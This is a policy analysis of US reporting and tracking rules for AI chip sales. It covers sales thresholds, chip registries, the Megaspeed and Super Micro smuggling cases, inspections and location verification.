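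In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models. This would have given the government information about cloud customers that sales reports usually lack. BIS did not finalise the proposal before the Biden administration ended.

### The AI diffusion framework

The most ambitious system was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It divided the world into three groups: the United States and 18 close partners, countries under an arms embargo, and everyone else. Most countries in the last group would have had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. That is roughly 50,000 high-end chips.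 A country could have doubled its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

To enforce a quota, BIS would have needed to know how many chips each country had received, which explains why it wanted the total TPP in licence applications. Large data-centre companies that BIS had approved in advance had to keep their computing power within geographical limits, which BIS would have measured on set reporting dates. According to the text on CustomsMobile, these companies also couldn't train the most advanced closed models outside certain countries without permission, although they could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25% of the computing used for the original training. BIS would have needed information about individual training runs, as well as chip counts, to check that condition.

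Under an exception for smaller buyers, a company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's quota. It first had to certify to the seller that it would stay within the limit. The seller couldn't easily check this, because the buyer might also be ordering elsewhere. Only the government could have added up the orders, and only if it received reports on all of them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a summary in an online collection of AI laws, lists reporting among the framework's safeguards.

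The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS abandoned it two days before that deadline. Because the reporting system was never tested, there is no record of what it would have cost sellers or whether it would have exposed smuggling.

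In spring 2026, press reports described a draft rule that would have tied government checks to order size. In November, BIS instead chose two new licence requirements, neither of which uses the number of chips in a single order as its main test.

### A registry of every chip

A sale report records who bought the chips on a given date, and no one has to update it when the buyer resells them. A registry would track each chip from owner to owner. People with quite different aims have proposed one.

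*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way for governments to verify that companies are obeying rules on large AI training runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep enough information for an inspector to confirm how it had produced the model. A company could evade this by training on chips that inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposes tracking chips from the few factories that can make them and checking that owners still have the chips they are supposed to have.

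Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied the idea to export controls in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They recommended that BIS create a chip registry and combine it with random inspections. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, discussed an international registry. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Governments could use the registry to see how much computing power different countries and companies held.

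In the Malaysian order, Nvidia would first register the serial numbers of the 600 H100s. The server maker would record receiving them and installing them in 75 servers. The distributor and the cloud company would each confirm the transfer to them, and the cloud company would enter the data centre's address. If the cloud company later sold 100 of the chips, it would have to name the new owner, who would confirm the purchase. The government could then find the current owner even if Nvidia did not know who it was.

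Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every data centre. If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to about 26%. An investigator would do better to focus on new companies and unusual orders, as long as some checks remain random so that smugglers can't predict them.

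Checks could also take place remotely. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in southern Malaysia and not in China. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method does not identify the chip's owner.

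There are serious objections to a registry:

- **False entries.** A front company can register as the owner and leave the real owner out. Inspections would find chips that had moved, but not a secret owner of chips that had stayed put.
- **Rented chips.** A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia for years without any transfer of ownership. A registry would need separate reports from cloud companies to show this.
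- **Chips already sold.** Nvidia has sold millions of accelerators, and a registry that began in 2027 would miss them unless owners had to register old chips too.
- **Security.** A complete registry would tell a hostile government where much of the world's AI computing power was.
- **Misuse by governments.** Sastry and colleagues warn that governing computing power can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend focusing on large-scale computing and leaving out consumer hardware.

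The objection about rented chips has become stronger since November 2026, because American policy now depends heavily on who uses the computing power. A registry would be more useful for catching companies that physically smuggle chips, especially if inspectors used it regularly. Without inspections, it would mostly record transfers by people who obey the law.

Congress has considered something close to a registry. The Chip Security Act, one of four bills the Select Committee was promoting in November 2026, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The version introduced in May 2025 would also require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the details. These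 reporting duties would not cover every sale, because they would apply only to companies with export licences, and an honest resale would not trigger the duty to report diversion. Another of the four bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the department to inform Congress before approving certain chip exports to China and other adversaries. Legislators would learn about licensed sales, but not about the unlicensed ones that made up most of the Select Committee's request.

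### Sales that no one reports

The November rule does not require a comparable buyer report in large parts of the market. As Morrison Foerster explain, the destination-based licence requirements cover the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five added countries. Most close American allies are outside these groups. If a German-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt, the sale normally needs no licence. The exporter files the servers' details with customs if they ship from the United States, but the American government may receive nothing if they ship from Taiwan.

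Sales within the United States don't require an export filing. Most American data centres use imported chips, so customs may have an import declaration naming the importer and the recipient. But the recipient could be a server maker, which can sell the finished servers to anyone in the country without telling BIS. A smuggler in the United States can therefore buy chips like any other domestic customer. BIS may have no chance to learn of the purchase until the chips leave the country, when the smuggler has a strong incentive to lie in the export filing.

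Treating these sales differently makes sense because export controls exist to keep chips from certain foreign users, and a report on every American university's purchase would give BIS a lot of paperwork about people it has no reason to investigate. For allied countries, BIS could require reports without requiring licences. In 2009, it let exporters ship certain thermal imaging cameras to a group of friendly countries without a licence but required regular reports.

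The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) couldn't simply extend the same arrangement to domestic sales. BIS describes Section 1753 of ECRA as authorising the regulation of exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A sale from a server maker in California to a data centre in Texas is none of these. BIS could ask about such sales in a survey under the Defense Production Act, but a permanent duty to report American buyers would probably need a new law.

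## Where to set the threshold

A duty to report chip sales needs a cut-off, because without one it would cover every researcher who buys a single graphics card. The Select Committee set its cut-off at 500 chips acquired since the start of 2020. Sellers can easily count chips, but the count is a poor guide to how much computing power a buyer has.

### What 500 chips amount to

A customer buying eight-chip servers would reach 500 chips with its 63rd server. The table shows the total processing performance (TPP) of 500 chips, based on Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia does not publish a price list, so the costs are rough estimates based on assumed prices of $12,000 for an H20, $10,000 for an A100, $30,000 for an H100 and $35,000 for a B200.

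| Chip | TPP of one chip | TPP of 500 | Rough cost of 500 | Chips needed for 26.9 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 1.2 million | $6 million | 11,400 |
| A100 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | $5 million | 5,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 7.9 million | $15 million | 1,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 18 million | $17.5 million | 750 |

The same number of chips can therefore represent a fifteenfold range of computing power. A company with 500 H20s would have been on the committee's list, but one with 499 B200s would not.

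The last column shows the annual limit for small buyers under the abandoned AI diffusion framework. A government notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, describes quantities within that limit as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The committee's threshold of 500 H100s between January 2020 and April 2025 averages about 95 a year, roughly an eighteenth of the framework's limit.

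The largest training clusters are hundreds of times bigger than 500 chips. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and xAI had about 200,000 accelerators at its Colossus site in Memphis in 2025. But a company can do serious work with 500. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 500 of them, training would have taken about 232 days.

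The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used different figures for different purposes. Its November 2026 rule sets the limit for Chinese tenants at 12 million TPP, less than half the framework's annual limit. BIS's reason is that data centres with this much computing power can train or run advanced models. Both limits are defensible, because running a model takes less computing power than training one, and an advanced model is not necessarily one of the most advanced. The right threshold depends on which of these activities the government wants to know about.

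The committee does not seem to have explained publicly why it chose 500, and Claims Journal and Tom's Hardware both reported the figure without a reason. The committee may have wanted to exclude small laboratories but include anyone who could have supplied a useful share of DeepSeek's chips, though this is a guess.

### Chips, computing power or money

A distributor can count chips from an invoice without knowing anything about chip design. A rule would still have to define "chip", since a B200 contains two large pieces of silicon in one package.

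A threshold in TPP counts a few powerful chips the same as many weak ones with the same total, but it does not account for memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, yet it has more memory and moves data to and from it faster. In a July letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called high-bandwidth memory "a critical factor for AI inference workloads" (running trained models). If the threshold were 7.9 million TPP, the equivalent of 500 H100s, a buyer could acquire more than 3,300 H20s without appearing on a list.

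BIS has already dealt with this problem in its licensing policy for China. The January 2026 rule limits both TPP and memory bandwidth, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A reporting rule could also set two thresholds and cover any buyer that exceeded either one.

Spending is a better guide to computing power than the number of chips, because more powerful chips cost more. At the prices above, $15 million buys about 3 million TPP in H20s or 15 million TPP in B200s, a fivefold difference, compared with a fifteenfold difference for equal numbers of chips. But prices rise in a shortage, and an invoice may combine the chips with servers and cables. A buyer and seller can also agree to understate the price, whereas an inspector can count the chips.

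### One order, one year or a running total

A threshold on single orders is the easiest for a seller to apply, because the seller has all the information it needs before shipping. The diffusion framework's exception for small buyers included such a threshold. According to a summary on JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' articles, any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice to BIS. A buyer could have avoided the notice by ordering 150 H100s at a time, but twelve such orders in a year would have exceeded the annual limit.

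The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit. The exception also excluded sales through distributors, according to *New BIS License Type C75*. Excluding them would have made the totals easier to check but ruled out the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier examples, which buys through a distributor.

The committee used a running total of purchases, which reveals buyers who build up a cluster slowly. But over a long enough period, it also catches almost every regular customer. A university that buys 100 chips a year and retires them after four years never has more than 400 in use, but in its fifth year its total reaches 500. For a permanent reporting duty, counting the chips a buyer has at one time would make more sense. The seller doesn't know which chips the buyer has scrapped or resold, so the buyer would have to report the number itself.

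### Affiliates and split orders

Suppose one owner controls companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and each company buys 400 H100s. No single company reaches 500, but together they have 1,200 chips with a total of 19 million TPP, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 97 days. The published descriptions of the committee's request don't specify whether Nvidia should have counted such companies separately or together.

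The diffusion framework did combine related companies in some of its limits. For one group of approved data-centre operators, the text on CustomsMobile counts chips owned by "the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". Counting from the holding company gives the full 1,200 chips, but counting from the Malaysian company could leave out the other two companies' chips, because sister companies are neither parents nor subsidiaries. A reporting rule should therefore start its count from the ultimate owner.

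Sellers would still have trouble adding up the orders. If the three companies use different distributors, no distributor sees orders for more than 400 chips. Nvidia or BIS could combine the sales, but only if distributors report sales below the threshold and identify who owns each buyer. Even that would fail if the owner put the companies in the names of friends or relatives.

American banks have faced the same problem for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, counting together all those made by or for the same person in one day. Deliberately splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring, and banks must report customers they suspect of it. They reported more than 900,000 suspected cases in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's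 Government Accountability Office.

Many law-enforcement officials told GAO the threshold helps them partly because criminals draw attention to themselves by trying to avoid it. But bankers said some customers split a transaction simply because they don't want to give personal details. An honest cloud company might likewise split its chip orders to hide its plans from competitors.

Buyers couldn't have split orders to avoid the committee's threshold, because no one knew about it until April 2025, but they could do so with a permanent one. The EAR already prohibit transactions intended to evade them, so BIS probably wouldn't need a new offence if it put the reporting duty in those rules. BIS would need sellers to notice patterns, such as a customer that repeatedly buys 490 chips.

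Banks have also found that adding transactions together can be expensive. Some collect information on people making cash transactions as small as $500, in case later ones take the total over $10,000. One large bank told GAO it had seen reports covering more than 750 people and businesses. Investigators said such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. A chip report could avoid this problem by listing each affiliate's purchases separately, alongside the group's total.

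### Lessons from the $10,000 cash report

The Treasury Department set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, told GAO that no one had recorded the reason for the figure. Officials thought it might come from a 1945 rule under the Trading with the Enemy Act that also used $10,000. This suggests that an arbitrary threshold can last for decades once banks have built their procedures around it.

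An amount of $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, and inflation was probably only one of the causes. GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, and that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

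In fiscal 2023, investigators viewed fewer than 3% of these reports filed over the previous ten years. They viewed 3.4% of those above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. The Treasury's estimates imply that each report costs a bank about $3.40, but some banks put the cost at $10 to $81.

A report that no one has opened may still be useful, because investigators search the collection by name and can't know in advance which names they will need. GAO's survey suggests that 96% of the agencies with direct access used the reports and 76% thought a higher threshold would hurt their work. But 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with banks' reports of suspicious activity, so the case for collecting so many routine reports is weaker than the agencies' support for them suggests.

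CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports a more favourable figure from the tax authority's criminal investigators, a 98% conviction rate in cases that used bank filings between fiscal 2023 and 2025. But those filings include suspicious-activity reports as well as cash reports, and federal prosecutors win most of their cases anyway, so the figure does not show how many convictions depended on a routine cash report.

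GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) found that 30% to 40% of cash reports covered routine deposits by large businesses. The Treasury had exempted some businesses, but most banks were reluctant to use the exemption because they were unsure of the procedures and worried about liability. A chip rule that exempted well-known cloud companies would need a simple test, such as a published list, or sellers might report those companies' purchases anyway to be safe.

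Two bills would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bankers' trade publication. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1799* (2026), got through committee in March 2026.

Five years between reviews would be too long for AI chips. Prices took half a century to rise about sevenfold, while the TPP of Nvidia's chips rose sevenfold between the A100 of 2020 and the B200, which reached customers about five years later. A fixed TPP threshold would cover orders of fewer and fewer chips, just as the cash threshold, which hasn't been adjusted for inflation, has come to cover smaller amounts in real terms. If the threshold were a fixed number of chips, buyers could stay just below it and get more computing power with each generation. BIS would have to review either kind of threshold every year or two.

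### A low threshold or a high one

A threshold of 500 chips would not overwhelm officials with reports the way the cash rule has. For every million chips sold, at most 2,000 final buyers can have 500 or more each, and the real number would be much lower because the largest companies buy so many. Officials could read every report at that volume. At a threshold of eight chips, the number in a single server, the maximum rises to 125,000, which is probably too many to read.

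Some smugglers would still buy too few chips to appear on the list. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over exports to China that included 400 A100s. The alleged front company was in Florida, outside the committee's eleven countries, but if a Malaysian company had bought the same 400 chips, it would also have stayed off the list. To catch such a company, the committee would have had to include many more universities, hospitals and small businesses.

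A much higher threshold would still catch a company like Megaspeed, which acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Even at $60,000 a chip, well above the prices in the table, $2 billion buys about 33,000 chips. A threshold of 10,000 chips would have included Megaspeed and left out most research institutions. But it would also have missed mid-sized buyers that could buy enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.

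New and established customers may need different thresholds. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Treasury is considering whether its rules should reflect how long a bank has known its customer. BIS could similarly set the threshold at 100 chips for a company's first two years as a customer and at 1,000 after that. This would focus attention on new buyers, and BIS already treats being new as a warning sign. However, smugglers could respond by buying an older company.

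BIS could also require sellers to report suspicious orders of any size. Banks must already report suspicious transactions at amounts well below the threshold for reporting cash transactions. Under the current guidance, a seller that can't resolve its doubts about a customer can drop the sale without telling anyone, and the customer can try another distributor. A report of the failed order would give BIS a lead, even if the customer ordered only 40 chips.

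## What a customer list shows and what it misses

In the largest known cases of suspected diversion, the buyers acquired thousands of chips, so the exact threshold would have made little difference. Whose name was in the sales records and what anyone did with that information mattered more. The table compares two smuggling investigations with a batch of sales to China in which the government knew the buyers from the start.

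| Case | Buyer in the records | Alleged or intended users | More than 500 chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Server makers in Nvidia's invoices, Megaspeed in the server makers' | Megaspeed and its customers, some with alleged military ties | Yes |
| Super Micro | Super Micro in Nvidia's invoices, a Southeast Asian company in Super Micro's | Customers in China | Yes |
| Licensed sales to China | Tencent, Alibaba and others in the licence files | The same companies and their cloud customers | Yes |

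Prosecutors alleged a link between the two smuggling cases in an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, but they have not yet proved it against any of the three defendants.

### Megaspeed

The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's chips between March 2024 and June 2025. At $60,000 a chip, including a share of the server's price, that is about 200,000 chips, or 400 times the Select Committee's threshold. The New York Times has reported that Megaspeed separated from a Chinese video-game company only in 2023. A customer list going back to 2020 would therefore have shown that Megaspeed bought nothing before the export controls and very large quantities afterwards.

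An investigator could then have compared the purchases with Megaspeed's electricity supply. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, 200,000 chips need 250 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 200,000 American homes use on average. Megaspeed could have rented space in other companies' data centres, so the electricity contracts might not have been in its name. But if nobody could identify data centres with that much power, some of the chips were probably somewhere else.

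Nvidia could have put Megaspeed on the list even though the company was mostly an indirect customer, because Nvidia knew it well enough to send its own compliance staff to visit.

The Commerce Department did not need the list to find Megaspeed. It opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Forlini (2026) dates the start to May 2024 in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*. If that is right, Commerce was investigating Megaspeed for about 14 of the 16 months in which the company acquired the $12 billion of chips.

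Knowing that Megaspeed was the buyer did not stop the sales, because most exports to Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence at the time. Nvidia says BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter requiring one for Megaspeed. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List only in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*), about two and a half years after the investigation began. BIS has also suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, so an affiliate left off the list would not automatically face them.

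The list would have been more useful to Congress, because the investigation was not public in April 2025 and legislators who saw Megaspeed's purchases could have asked the department what it was doing about them.

A customer list would have been a poor guide to what happened after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The joint statement dates this block to June 2025, Huang dates it to July, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, dates it to October. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxes during a site visit. Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia's chips after the block, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At $60,000 each, that is about 13,000 chips.

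The later the block actually began, the fewer of those imports may have breached it. But Teter's testimony suggests that server makers may not have known about the block. In that case, a list based on Nvidia's own decisions could have shown the customer as cut off while the chips kept arriving. To find those chips, an investigator would have needed the server makers' records or import declarations from the countries where the chips arrived.

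The government's own inquiry also slowed down, for reasons still in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce halted the inquiry after the lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked Commerce to pause. Both accounts could be true, and the Justice Department did take the lead in the criminal investigation. A list of buyers can't prevent this kind of delay, but it might lead Congress to notice it sooner.

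Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The December indictment alleges that other people diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, and all three defendants are individuals. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement.

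### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is an American server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a sales manager in Taiwan, an outside contractor and the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who favours tighter export controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the indictment described a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers to China through Malaysia.

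A smaller figure from the case, more than $510 million, is the value of the servers that prosecutors allege reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. The sales manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

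Nvidia's direct customer was an American company, so it fell outside the eleven countries in the Select Committee's request. The Southeast Asian company that bought the servers would have belonged on the list if Nvidia had recorded its name. Even at $60,000 a chip, $510 million buys 8,500 chips, so the company would have passed the threshold many times over within weeks. The size of its purchases alone would have justified a closer look, particularly if it had no data centre large enough to house the chips.

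If the allegations are true, Super Micro's account of where the servers were going would have been of little use. Know-your-customer rules rely on the seller wanting to find out who the buyer is, or at least fearing the penalty for not asking, but prosecutors accuse two of the seller's own people of taking part. A list compiled from the company's records could have named the buyer correctly and still given a false destination.

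Nvidia was better placed to check independently, and some evidence suggests it did so in other cases. Teter testified that Nvidia blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers. He thought Nvidia's earliest worry about diversion to China, in 2025, "probably" also involved Super Micro, but he did not think it was the Liaw case.

The December indictment adds an alleged scheme in which even an honest seller would have had trouble identifying the real buyers. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies as a front, ordering servers in their names for Megaspeed and customers in China. He is a fugitive and has not answered the charges in court.

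If the allegation is true, an accurate list of invoiced buyers would have named Shao's companies and understated Megaspeed's purchases. Adding up orders by owner would not have corrected the undercount, because nothing in the announcement suggests that Megaspeed owned those companies. An investigator would have had to trace the payments or the servers, and the payments might not have led to Megaspeed, since prosecutors say Shao financed the purchases.

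Checking Shao's other businesses might have raised suspicion. The Justice Department says one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to an AFP report carried by The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). That may not be the company that ordered the servers, so a seller that screened only the buyer's name could have missed the connection.

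Feith cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers also included two Chinese universities that were close to the military and already on the Entity List. A seller that had their names could have found them there with an ordinary search. But a list of large buyers could easily have left the universities out, because a university laboratory may need only a few servers.

Huang told the Senate that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". The long chain in the Shao allegations partly supports him. But Liaw and Chang worked for Nvidia's direct customer, so if the charges are true, some of the people responsible were only one step from Nvidia.

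### Chips that BIS approved for China

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published government records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The committee highlighted approvals for companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military.

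The approvals don't establish that 879,000 chips went to such companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Feith told the Senate that China had not received any H200s as of April. Some of the chips may have arrived since, but the licence records don't show how many.

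Only some of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total.

Some buyers were added to that list only after BIS had approved their licences, so a search during the licence review would not have found them. Tencent and Alibaba have both denied being military companies. The list mainly affects Pentagon contracts and does not by itself prohibit chip sales to the companies on it, so BIS must decide how much weight to give it.

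Tencent's approval alone was 300 times the Select Committee's threshold. A list of large buyers would have given BIS no new information, because BIS already had each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated use. The disagreement is about whether these companies should have the chips at all. More customer information can't settle that, though the existing information did allow Mast to challenge the approvals in public.

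The licence files were also incomplete. A cloud company such as Alibaba rents computing power to many others, so its name identifies the operator of the chips but not everyone who will use them. The January 2026 rule requires a list of certain remote users, but the buyer supplies it.

### Estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip can count as two or more. Feith, who cited the estimate to the Senate, put the median at about a third of China's total AI computing power.

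The top of that range is more than five times the bottom. The median is close to the geometric mean of the two ends (about 680,000), which is typical when researchers multiply several uncertain quantities. An error in any of those quantities can change the result by a large factor. The range is too wide to show whether a new rule has reduced smuggling by, say, 20%.

In an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They drew heavily on press reports of individual smuggling operations. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. This figure is a minimum because it includes only the sales that the newspaper's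 reporters could document.

The criminal cases account for a small part of Epoch AI's median estimate. At $60,000 a chip, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 42,000 chips. If they were all B200s, which have about 2.3 times the H100's processing performance, they would equal about 95,000 H100s, a seventh of the median and a third of the low end. Either smugglers whom prosecutors haven't charged moved most of the chips, or the true number is near the bottom of the range.

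Megaspeed's purchases could make up much of the difference, but only if the chips physically went to China. A Chinese company that rents Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia may get the same computing power without any smuggling. The smuggling estimates therefore don't measure all the American computing power available to Chinese companies.

### Inspecting the data centre

An inspector who visits a data centre can check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The joint statement does not include their findings.

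BIS can make only a limited number of such visits. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to Fist and Grunewald. It carried out about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide that year, covering every kind of product it controls. Its budget has grown since then, but inspecting 1,000 foreign chip buyers once a year would take two-thirds as many visits as it made in 2023.

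A customer list would help BIS choose which buyers to visit. BIS could start with companies that have bought more chips than their data centres could run, then add others at random. Megaspeed would have ranked near the top by that measure. The small front companies would rank lower, if they were on the list at all.

Inspectors also need permission from the host country. Singapore cooperated in the Megaspeed case. China has long required American end-use checks to have its commerce ministry's approval. Under a policy that BIS adopted in 2022, a Chinese company can end up on the Entity List if its government keeps blocking a check, so the buyer has a reason to want the check to go ahead, though inspectors still can't enter without the government's permission.

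A visit can also mislead. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers passed American inspections by showing replica servers after the real ones had left for China.

Replicas make random checks much less effective. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, inspectors recognise a replica with probability *d*, and they check *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one problem is

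1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors recognise only one replica in ten, 300 checks have a 26% chance of exposing the problem, compared with 95% if inspectors recognise every replica. The 26% figure may be too high, because the formula treats each check as independent, and an inspector fooled by one replica will probably be fooled by the next. Making inspectors better at identifying genuine chips could therefore help more than having them check more machines.

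Nvidia's own visit to Megaspeed was useful even without a count of the chips. Megaspeed refused to open some boxes, which gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling to it. A seller can turn down a sale without proof of wrongdoing, and the refusal did not prove that the boxes held smuggled chips, or any chips. An honest company might have refused because the boxes held another customer's confidential equipment.

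### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Replicas would be much less useful if chips could prove their identity. Brass and Aarne examined location verification, in which a chip signs a timed reply with a secret key that a replica doesn't have.

The timing doesn't have to be very precise to tell Singapore from China. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal through optical fibre would need about 20 milliseconds to get there and back. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply in 15 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Hainan or mainland China. A slower reply wouldn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or China.

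The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require this kind of check for exported chips. Feith urged senators to pass it in June 2026, and House chairmen were still calling for its passage on 12 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The May 2025 version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to begin requiring location verification, so even quick passage would do little about the chips that smugglers have already moved.

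Location verification could have exposed the diversion alleged in the Super Micro case soon after the servers left Southeast Asia. The chips could not have replied from China to a server in Malaysia fast enough to pass the check, and they would not have replied if their new owners had kept them offline.

The authorities would then have to decide what a missing reply means. A chip may fail to reply because a smuggler has disconnected it, because it is waiting in a warehouse, or because an honest laboratory keeps its computers off the internet. BIS could require the owner to explain any long gap in replies, and could send an inspector if the explanation was unconvincing. If sellers ignored missing replies, the system would do little to deter smugglers.

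For the licensed sales, the system would confirm that Tencent's chips had gone to China, as BIS had allowed. It could also show whether they were near the approved data centre, if a trusted server was close enough to measure from. It could not show whether Tencent had let someone else use them.

### Nvidia's tracking programme

Nvidia announced a similar system on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang began testifying to Congress. Cloud companies based outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which shows where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes software that lets customers prove their chips' identity and location and produces records that BIS can use in its audits.

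Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a service customers could choose to install. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about half as many as Megaspeed alone may have acquired. With the new requirement, it should cover considerably more. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment, and a new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board.

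Unlike sales records, the software could have helped Nvidia check where Megaspeed's chips were. If Nvidia had known which serial numbers the server makers had sent to Megaspeed, it could have compared them with the chips reporting from Megaspeed's data centres. But chips in unopened boxes and chips that had gone to China and stayed offline would both have been missing from the reports, so someone would still have had to open the boxes to tell them apart.

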